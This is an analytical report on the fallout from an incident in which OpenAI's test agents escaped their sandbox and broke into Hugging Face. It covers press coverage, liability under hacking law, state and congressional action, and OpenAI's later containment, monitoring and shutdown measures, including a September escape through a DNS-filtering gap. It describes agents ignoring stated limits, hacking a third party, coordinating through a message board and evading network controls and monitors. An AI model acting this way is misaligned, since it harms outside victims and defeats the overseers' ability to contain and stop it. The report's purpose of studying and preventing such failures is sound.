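The same day, OpenAI posted on X that it was conducting a "thorough review" with outside advisers and its Safety and Security Committee. According to Constantin, OpenAI had agreed to neither request by July 27.

Delangue had asked OpenAI for traces that the entire research community could study. OpenAI later met this request in part by showing the METR–Redwood investigators the agents' transcripts and including extracts from the agents' reasoning in its technical report. Everyone else has had to rely mostly on summaries and a few quotations.

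OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the full traces, which would have included working attacks and other people's credentials. The traces might also have shown competitors how its research model works through problems, though this commercial reason is less persuasive to outsiders. OpenAI could have released an edited set, but removing the dangerous parts from so many long transcripts would have taken a lot of work.

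The trusted access OpenAI had already given Hugging Face helps one company's security team, but Delangue wanted computing power for a much larger group. It is unclear whether OpenAI later provided any of the $100 million.

In a CBS interview on August 2, Delangue called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by AI, according to Benzinga's *Hugging Face CEO Calls for Mandatory Disclosure of AI Cyberattacks* (2026). He also argued that keeping advanced models from the public would not solve the problem, because "these problems happened on unreleased models".

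He was mostly right about the Hugging Face attack, since an unreleased model carried out most of it. His example supports disclosure well, because outsiders cannot know about an accident inside a company's tests unless somebody reports it. It supports releasing models less well, because a public release could make deliberate attacks easier even if it didn't affect accidents like this one.

### Law enforcement and legal claims

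Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had reported the attack to "law enforcement agencies", without naming them. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the FBI was among them, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeated this. The FBI declined to comment to Forlini, who wrote on July 29 that it was still unknown whether or when Hugging Face had told the bureau.

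Hugging Face did not know who the attacker was when it made its report, and five days later it was publicly working with OpenAI. The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw the report, and the outcome is still unclear. Delangue's remark about intent would make it awkward for the company to push for a prosecution, but American authorities can pursue a case without the victim's support.

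Delangue also told CNN that Hugging Face was not suing OpenAI for the time being, according to *Nem perelné az OpenAI-t a Hugging Face, de kártérítés szeretne*, published on August 1 by the Hungarian site PCWPlus. The possibility of a later lawsuit may have given his requests some extra weight.

### Commercial interests

Hugging Face's advice to keep an open-weight model ready was also good for its business, because many companies would download one from its site. The $100 million of computing would have gone to developers who use its platform. These interests help explain why the company emphasized the refusals, but they don't make its account of them less believable.

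OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it had a reason to prefer trusted access as the answer to Hugging Face's complaint. It also had a reason to control how much came out about the attack. Axios reported that Sam Altman was in Washington in the last week of July to push for a quick rollout of OpenAI's latest model, and raw records of OpenAI's agents breaking into another company could have hurt that effort.

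The chipmaker NVIDIA also had an interest in the argument. In late July it announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group working on security with both open and closed models. Hugging Face joined, but OpenAI was not a member. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, also signed an open letter that summer arguing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity".

On September 3 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face goes from a ‘scrappy’ startup named after an emoji*, Forlini (2026) explains that several big AI companies with closed models are developing their own chips, so NVIDIA expects open-weight models to become an important source of revenue. She suspects that the publicity from the attack helped bring about the offer. Delangue said only that "this summer the planets aligned".

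NVIDIA was interested in Hugging Face before the attack. It invested in 2023, when the company was worth $4.5 billion. The Financial Times reported that in 2025 Hugging Face turned down a further $500 million from NVIDIA, which would have valued the company at $7 billion, to protect its independence. Delangue would not confirm that offer. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

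## How the press, outside experts and officials responded

The first journalists to cover OpenAI's admission had little information beyond two company blog posts. Hugging Face had described the attack without knowing who was behind it, so only OpenAI could explain how and why it happened.

### The first two days of coverage

Fatimah's July 22 article for DW draws on reports by AP, AFP and Reuters, so it is a reasonable guide to the big news agencies' coverage. It opens with OpenAI saying that its models "went rogue" and hacked Hugging Face. Scientific American's first report, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026), adds that the agent "ran amok". Both articles present the rogue agent as something OpenAI had admitted. A second Scientific American article that day, *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), instead attributes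 the word "rogue" to headlines and links to a July 21 New York Times report as an example.

As political background, DW reported that in June President Trump had ordered federal reviews of the most powerful AI systems, and that OpenAI had delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. DW also quoted a post by Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, saying his company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated. Hugging Face had not mentioned that suspicion on July 16.

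The Record was more sceptical. It pointed out that the two companies described different routes into Hugging Face's systems, and asked who was liable and when companies should have to disclose such incidents. It also asked whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not analysed it with an open-weight model. OpenAI's later account partly answers that question. The company's own alert started the investigation, but OpenAI needed Hugging Face's reply to recognise its part in the attack.

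The early coverage contained several errors:

- **One agent.** DW and both Scientific American articles describe a single agent. Roughly 700 took part.
- **The motive.** Stokel-Walker wrote that the agent broke in to get hidden answers. Most of the agents that investigators studied were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.
- **The outcome.** Cameron wrote that the agent "tried to hack into" Hugging Face, when it had in fact broken in.
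- **The way in.** Willison guessed that the attacker had probably made Hugging Face load an old, less secure version of its own dataset software. Hugging Face's timeline describes different weaknesses.

The first two errors came from OpenAI's statement, and reporters could not have corrected them before the August reports. Cameron's error was easier to avoid, because Hugging Face had reported a successful break-in on July 16. No news organisation challenged OpenAI's account with its own reporting until July 24, when Reuters revealed how late the company had noticed the break-in.

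### What AI executives and researchers wanted to know

Forlini reported that by July 24 several well-known people in the industry were asking OpenAI for more information. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wanted far more detail about the attack. She also wanted to know how AI companies use their own models internally, not only how they test products before release.

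John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at the rival company Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know whether the "top-level agent" had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted from its values, and how it had justified what it did. The METR–Redwood report later showed that, contrary to Schulman's guess, no agent was in charge. Agents often justified the hacking on the grounds that their tasks seemed impossible and other agents were already doing it.

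The security company Penligent published a table of eight things OpenAI had not disclosed, though some, such as which models were involved, were already partly known. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, thought the whole industry should prepare for more such attacks. Asked about the incident at a press event on July 23, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating.

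OpenAI eventually answered many of the questions about the attack, but it could not have met Toner's wider request alone, because she was asking about the whole industry.

### Was "rogue" the right word?

Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue". "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker, adding that it did so by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals. He said hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

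Both men spoke a day after the announcement, when nobody outside OpenAI had read the agents' reasoning. The evidence published since then supports Woodward's view of the motive. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a few held back on ethical grounds.

The evidence contradicts Woodward's claim that the agents did what OpenAI asked. OpenAI had told them to use the assigned flaw, and some of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds. His explanation also doesn't address how the agents acted as a group, since some ended their own runs to gather information for others.

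In a more general objection, a Bluesky user told Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, that the only intent comes from the prompt, not the model. That is partly a dispute about what "intent" means. The objection does little to explain this case, because these prompts set limits and the agents knowingly ignored them.

Hobbhahn's limited sense of "rogue" therefore fits best, but the word is a poor choice for a headline because many readers will take it to mean that a machine has turned against its makers. It can also distract from OpenAI's responsibility. Newton argues in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that AI companies are responsible for their models' actions and do not fully control those models. Both were true in July, since OpenAI chose the test and the safeguards but failed for days to notice that its agents had left.

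### A familiar security failure

Many security specialists focused more on the test environment than on the agents. Dan Guido, who runs the security company Trail of Bits, blamed poor containment during a test with the safeguards off. Jake Williams of the advisory firm IANS Research suspected that OpenAI's controls had failed, and asked why any business would trust OpenAI with sensitive data again. Klonick (2026) quotes both in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*.

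The security company Rapid7 explains why defenders would recognise the pattern. OpenAI relied on one controlled opening, which protects a system only if it can withstand an attack. Companies often treat package servers as routine infrastructure, but one that stands between a capable agent and the internet has to be as secure as a firewall.

Joshua Saxe, a co-founder of Abundant Security who used to work on AI security at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that the test itself was "totally normal", but that OpenAI probably should have run it without any connection to outside networks. That would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to supply in advance all the software packages that agents might need. Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, was surprised that OpenAI had only recently added monitoring that follows an agent's whole series of actions. He thought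 such monitoring should be standard.

Those who called the problem "familiar" were largely right. Agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet in May, and the message board did not depend on an advanced exploit. But the word can make the problem sound easier than it was. The agents also found zero-days, and ordinary containment advice doesn't account for hundreds of programs working together to escape their sandboxes.

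Hugging Face was also an unusually exposed target. Willison (2026) quotes the software developer Martin Alderson, who notes that the company has an enormous number of services that run untrusted models and code. The attack is therefore weaker evidence of how such agents would perform against other targets, such as a bank.

Advice for defenders has started to change. In its post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that companies tune their alerts for many agents acting at once in short bursts, according to a co-author's comments on SANS's *SEC536* page. It also recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that someone be authorized in advance to shut it down. That authority could have helped OpenAI on June 27, when its on-call staff advised against stopping a suspicious run.

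### Unequal access and the safety argument

Willison considered the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models makes software harder to secure, because Hugging Face had to defend itself with a weaker model after commercial ones refused. He also thought the US government had misunderstood these models when it restricted Anthropic's Fable in June. Fable was more likely than Anthropic's Mythos to refuse to turn flaws into working attacks, and he considered that the important difference between the two.

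Platformer reported that the Trump administration had required AI companies to limit their models' hacking abilities before release. If so, the companies could not have solved Hugging Face's problem entirely on their own.

People worried about AI safety drew a different lesson. Hobbhahn said OpenAI was lucky that its agents had hit another AI company rather than ordinary people. Saxe expected the incident to look like a turning point, because failures in testing could now damage real systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI renewed his call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI.

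Some safety experts argued that OpenAI should already have stopped work under its own rules. The company says in its safety framework that it will halt development of a model with "Critical" hacking ability until it has adequate safeguards. Newton thought the Hugging Face attack seemed to meet the definition of "Critical". OpenAI did not answer when he asked.

That conclusion was probably premature, because the definition requires success against many well-defended systems. The agents broke into one type of package server and a few services at one company, partly by using passwords that people had left in public. The framework's alternative test, which covers new kinds of attack by a model given only a broad goal, is closer to what happened. But Hugging Face thought that a capable human could have exploited the same weaknesses.

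An AI system attacked a real company without its developer's knowledge, which safety researchers had warned about and many people had dismissed as science fiction. The incident is useful evidence about whether developers can control their AI systems, but much weaker evidence about whether a future system could escape permanently or cause a catastrophe.

### Was it publicity?

Some people thought the disclosure was marketing. One Bluesky user told Newton that OpenAI depends on investment and had every reason to boast about a secret, very powerful model. Newton called the idea of a marketing stunt "ridiculous", since OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and ended up with law enforcement involved. He discloses in his newsletter that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI.

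Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, makes a better version of the complaint. She argues that OpenAI described a failure of its own controls as proof of how capable its models were, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement". She does not think OpenAI staged the attack. She adds that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its offer of trusted access turned the victim into a customer. The historian Lee Vinsel calls this kind of thing criti-hype, meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps promote it.

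OpenAI's mention of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and its silence about the earlier warnings support her reading. She goes too far in concluding that the models escaped because "someone left the door open". That describes the anonymous access to Artifactory quite well, but agents also had to discover new flaws to get out. The announcement has also been damaging as publicity, given the subpoenas and the lawsuit that followed.

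### Could anyone be prosecuted?

Schneier asked in August why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the attack with the Morris worm, a program released by a graduate student in 1988 that spread through much of the early internet. He also thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would cause an international crisis. He is probably right that a Chinese company would be treated differently, but that reaction would not settle whether anyone had committed a crime.

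The law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, thinks the incident "looks exactly like a crime". Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, also thinks a federal crime was probably committed but sees "no obvious defendant". The agents chose the target, and nobody can put an AI model on trial.

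The fullest argument for liability comes from three lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*. They point to a part of the law that covers recklessness. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI knowingly ran a risk when it told a very capable model to hack, removed its safeguards and left it a route to the internet. They cite two cases in support:

- **United States v. Morris (1991).** An appeals court upheld the student's conviction although the worm had spread without further direction from him.
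- **Bowen v. Porsche Cars (2021).** A judge let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had caused damage it did not intend.

Evidence published after they wrote strengthens the case for recklessness. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, let a suspicious run continue in June, and restarted the tests in July, two days after learning that someone had taken over Artifactory. seldo adds that two months before the attack, the ExploitGym paper, which has co-authors from OpenAI, described agents looking for weaknesses beyond the one assigned to them.

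The wording of the law is a serious obstacle, though. The recklessness clause applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then "recklessly causes damage". A prosecutor would therefore have to show that the access was intentional, even if the damage was only reckless, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant its agents to enter Hugging Face's servers.

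The two precedents do not remove this obstacle. Morris deliberately released his worm on a live network and Porsche deliberately sent its update to customers' cars, whereas OpenAI had meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. Some of the agents wrote that they had no permission to attack Hugging Face, and a prosecutor might argue that their understanding counts as the company's. But according to Cohen and colleagues, no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

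In June, Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Cohen and colleagues think the order exposes companies to new criminal risks. It may make prosecutors more interested in such cases, but an executive order cannot change what the law defines as a crime. It is unclear whether federal prosecutors have considered charging OpenAI.

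A victim can also sue for damage or loss under the same law. Hugging Face could easily show a loss because it rebuilt so many machines, but it would still need to prove that OpenAI had violated the law, which again depends on intent. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a safeguard and who approved it, because a documented risk assessment can help defend against a claim of recklessness. Their firm sells advice on these matters, so it has some interest in making the danger sound urgent.

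### Congress and the states

Officials mostly pursued routes that do not depend on proving criminal intent.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | Step |
|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act |
| August 3 | Attorneys general of 15 states | Asked OpenAI to preserve records and stop such tests |
| August | California's attorney general | Announced a formal investigation |
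| August 20 | Alabama's attorney general | Issued a subpoena, with answers due on September 14 |
| September 9 | Senator Josh Hawley | Sent 16 questions, with answers due on October 1 |
| Late September | California's attorney general | Served a subpoena on OpenAI |
| November 16 | California's attorney general | Sued OpenAI |

#### Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. The companies would have to report safety incidents and be able to shut down or slow their systems, or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick argues that a kill switch is the wrong remedy for careless testing. The July attack supports her argument, since OpenAI could not have used a switch before it knew anything was wrong. She does, however, recommend a reporting requirement, which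 the bill includes.

Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation after reading OpenAI's August report. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that he called OpenAI's handling of the test "reckless" because the company did not act more forcefully once staff knew about the agents' behaviour. He also complained about redactions and demanded internal documents. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the phrase "new, disturbing evidence" from his letter.

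Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, separately asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information for assessing its models. OpenAI told both Van Hollen and Hawley that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). The two senators were also responding to public warnings from AI researchers that week. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set safety rules. The bill would go far beyond what is needed to prevent a repeat of the July attack.

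#### The 15-state letter and Alabama's subpoena

Whitford (2026) notes in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* that the 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's, are all Republicans. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they asked OpenAI, without a court order, to stop testing advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They also told it not to punish whistleblowers.

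A long halt would have deprived OpenAI of the tests it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. The letter also repeated the unconfirmed claim that monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests.

Alabama went further and issued a subpoena under its law against deceptive trade practices. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) called the incident an "AI lab leak". Its *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, including one for the names of all staff who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing. The answers could show who at OpenAI knew about the warnings in May and June, which is unclear from the published reports. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI met Alabama's deadline or Hawley's.

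### California's reporting law and lawsuit

A California law, SB 53, already required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Jonathan Snow of the governor's emergency services office told a state hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents, such as injuries or dangerously deceptive behaviour, and only when they happen outside an evaluation.

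Such an exception is understandable, because evaluations are meant to provoke bad behaviour and a company that had to report every case might test less. But it makes little sense once an agent leaves the test and attacks someone else. Snow's office said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and was then running for Congress, said that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. An auditor might have noticed that agents were using Artifactory to communicate, but a yearly audit could easily have missed a problem that developed between April and July. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they did not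 regret opposing it, and Khanna said that regulation should be federal.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, therefore had to rely on more general laws. His office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was examining the attack and other incidents involving OpenAI's models. He filed suit in San Francisco about seven weeks later.

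The California Attorney General's Office bases its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on state unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises misled the public. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices.

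Much of this agrees with what OpenAI has published, but the complaint is wrong on one point that matters to the argument about oversight. It says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI, it already knew from its own alert that agents were attacking its systems when Hugging Face's reply revealed their link to that attack.

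OpenAI responded that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta himself called the attack one of "80 known incidents". Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed an evaluation in which agents took unapproved actions on the live internet, according to a Lawfare podcast.

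Similar incidents elsewhere support OpenAI's complaint that it was singled out, but they do not show that its precautions were adequate. They could also help Bonta, because a danger that every lab knows about is easier to foresee. As of early December 2026, the case is still at an early stage. Bonta wants a court to change how OpenAI works now, so the outcome may depend largely on whether the company has fixed the problems that led to the attack.

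## What OpenAI did after the announcement

OpenAI acted on all five promises in its July 21 statement. Other companies can confirm some of the work that involved them. But almost all the evidence for OpenAI's internal changes, which matter most for preventing another escape, comes from OpenAI itself.

### Containment from July 20 to 29

The first promise was to put strict controls on OpenAI's infrastructure, even if this slowed research. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders had started on July 20, the day before the announcement, when they blocked ExploitGym from running and took it off the list of available tests. They cut the research sandboxes off from Artifactory, then removed it from that environment completely. They also required every job in the sandboxes to run inside a small virtual machine, and at first denied all of these jobs outbound network access.

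Removing Artifactory was a much tougher response than that of July 5 and 6, when OpenAI kept using the software. The removal also protected the sandboxes from undiscovered flaws in Artifactory.

OpenAI's research did slow, as the company had warned when it made the promise. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a pause on any run of its most advanced models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided job by job what could restart.

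Shutting down the research model took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that every job using models from its family had stopped, and OpenAI had locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it shut down another version from the same family that had been getting little traffic.

That last discovery came a day after OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model. The announcement may have been true of the model that attacked Hugging Face, but the leftover version suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of where closely related models were running.

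### The promises that involved other companies

OpenAI promised to investigate the attack jointly with Hugging Face. It later contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, probably by supplying the account of the escape.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Artifactory flaw is the best confirmed of the five promises. JFrog publicly acknowledged OpenAI's findings on July 27. OpenAI says it also helped JFrog reproduce the problems and check that the patches worked.

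OpenAI had already given Hugging Face trusted access when it published the July 21 statement, and it said so again a week later. It did not say which models Hugging Face received or how Hugging Face's security team used them.

### The August plan

The fifth promise, stronger protection in training and testing, was the vaguest and needed the most work. OpenAI set out its plan in the August 18 post and gave more detail in the technical report eight days later.

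OpenAI assumes that agents will sometimes defeat a control, so its plan uses several independent ones. High-risk jobs may not reach the internet, either directly or through another system. The only exception is a service that supplies cached web material, which jobs may use only when a task needs it. Separate firewalls enforce these limits, and other controls are meant to stop a compromised program from changing its own network rules.

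High-risk code must also run inside a virtual machine. This alone would not have been enough in July, when two agents took over their virtual machines, so it makes sense to keep the network controls separate.

#### Monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a short piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's written reasoning and check what it has done with its tools. The internal detectors are useful because a model may not write down its plans.

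OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams at any hour. If those teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

On June 27, staff let a suspicious run continue. Under the new rule, they must stop a run after a serious alert unless they can show that nothing is wrong. Staff who are paged may end the experiment themselves.

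OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. In August the company required monitoring for training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and for any tool use by Astra.

#### What was in force and what was not

The technical report lists most of these measures under "Changes made", including several that OpenAI was still developing. The table separates them by their status in late August.

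| In force | Still being built or extended |
|---|---|
| ExploitGym disabled and Artifactory removed from the research sandboxes | Tighter limits on outbound connections across all research clusters |
| Virtual machines required for high-risk code | Continuous attacks by OpenAI's own models to test the sandboxes |
| Monitoring required for the training and tests described above | Monitoring of every job in which a model uses tools |
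| Round-the-clock paging for the most serious alerts | A company-wide tool for stopping tests by type |
| The 30-minute rule for pausing | Automatic shutdown if staff do not respond |
| | Rules on which teams must respond and who may approve a restart |

OpenAI also planned changes to training. In July an agent with an impossible task gained nothing by reporting it. OpenAI wrote that it was expanding its use of graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It was also building exercises to teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, such as the message board. These changes address the causes of the attack more directly than a better sandbox does, but it is harder to tell whether they have worked.

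Outsiders have not published a check of these measures, although CrowdStrike helped OpenAI identify improvements.

### Why OpenAI paused training in August

In the August 18 post, OpenAI also said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them with simulated attacks and extend its monitoring. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which had not started by August 26.

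The August 18 post gives both the Hugging Face attack and Astra as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI played down the first reason when it spoke to reporters. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made the work more urgent. OpenAI's safety framework already called for a pause at the Critical level, and the company has not said whether it would have paused without Astra, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole pause to the July attack. The containment steps of July 20 and the plan in the technical report are much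 more clearly responses to the attack.

According to Fortune, this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor its competitor Anthropic was stopping development altogether, and that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023.

### The escape of September 20

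A month later the new protections failed to keep an agent offline. On September 20 an internal research model was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It had a search tool, but it also tried and failed to contact search engines directly. It then found a gap in how its environment filtered DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI.

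TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and announced the pause on September 25. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI said the incident was less serious than earlier ones and that customers could keep using ChatGPT as normal. It blocked the route in two independent layers and decided to start a new training run, with more measures to improve the model's behaviour, instead of resuming the old one.

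#### What it says about the earlier fixes

Detection took 15 minutes in September, down from 11 days in July. The September agent also did far less damage, since it contacted a public chatbot and is not known to have broken into another company. The quick alert may have helped limit the damage, but the agent might not have gone further even without it.

Containment had improved less than the August plan suggested. OpenAI had said it designed its network controls so that one compromise would not open a way to the internet, but a single gap in DNS filtering opened one. Either the second layer did not cover this route or OpenAI had not finished installing it. The task may also have fallen outside the strictest rules, which OpenAI reserved in August for Astra and hacking-related work.

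OpenAI responded too slowly even by its own standard. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff should have paused the run within 30 minutes of being paged unless they could show it was a false alarm. The run continued for about two hours beyond that limit. OpenAI had said in August that automatic shutdown was unfinished, so the shutdown's failure is less surprising than the delay after a person had seen the alert.

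When the permitted tools were not enough, the agent looked for another way out, much as agents had done with Artifactory. OpenAI's reward system would already have penalised such an escape. One case cannot show how often the newer models behave this way, but it is a good reason not to rely on training alone.

### Offline training and a faster way to stop

Three days before the pause ended, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any advanced reinforcement learning run continues. But it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on its framework.

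The more concrete change was to take training offline. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes offline environments for training and testing. OpenAI had its strongest models attack these environments, and the paper reports that they found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Agents had done all three in July. It is much better for OpenAI to find such weaknesses in a deliberate test, but the findings also show that its containment was still flawed.

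In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI jobs. According to 日本時事新聞, it can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works in the systems that run the models, so it does not rely on researchers building a stop button into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the most advanced research models stop producing output.

This provides the company-wide tool that OpenAI was developing in August, and it should prevent a repeat of the failed shutdown in September. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system gives the order. In September a person had seen the alert within 18 minutes, so the tool would have helped only if somebody had used it. OpenAI now also stops a job automatically when its monitors detect that a research model has reached the internet.

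### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, brings these measures together. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had tightened its requirements for training, testing and release after the July attack. The document divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review before it moves to the next:

- **Research.** The model trains offline. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think training can yet be trusted to prevent harm by itself.
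- **Internal use.** Staff use the model for ordinary work outside the sandbox. OpenAI relies more on the model's training, on classifiers and on monitoring.
- **Public release.** OpenAI adds outside testing for its most capable models and investigates misuse after release.

The July agents belonged to the first stage, where the rules are now far stricter. In the second stage, internal use, a model can reach the internet and OpenAI's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure, so the safety review has to catch problems that a sandbox would otherwise contain. OpenAI calls the move to this stage a major change in risk. It tests the model's behaviour beforehand, monitors all use of its most advanced models and generally requires staff using Codex to turn on auto-review, in which a second model checks risky commands.

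OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which consists of its own safety leaders, may review decisions at each stage, and the board-level Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI says it may stop training or withhold a model if there isn't enough evidence that the model is safe.

The document also covers disclosure, a weak point in the July 21 statement. OpenAI says it will investigate any failed safeguard, even if it caused no harm, and make it public where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI had a recent reason to set clearer rules. According to TechSpot, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics site in June, but Australian authorities did not hear about it until September.
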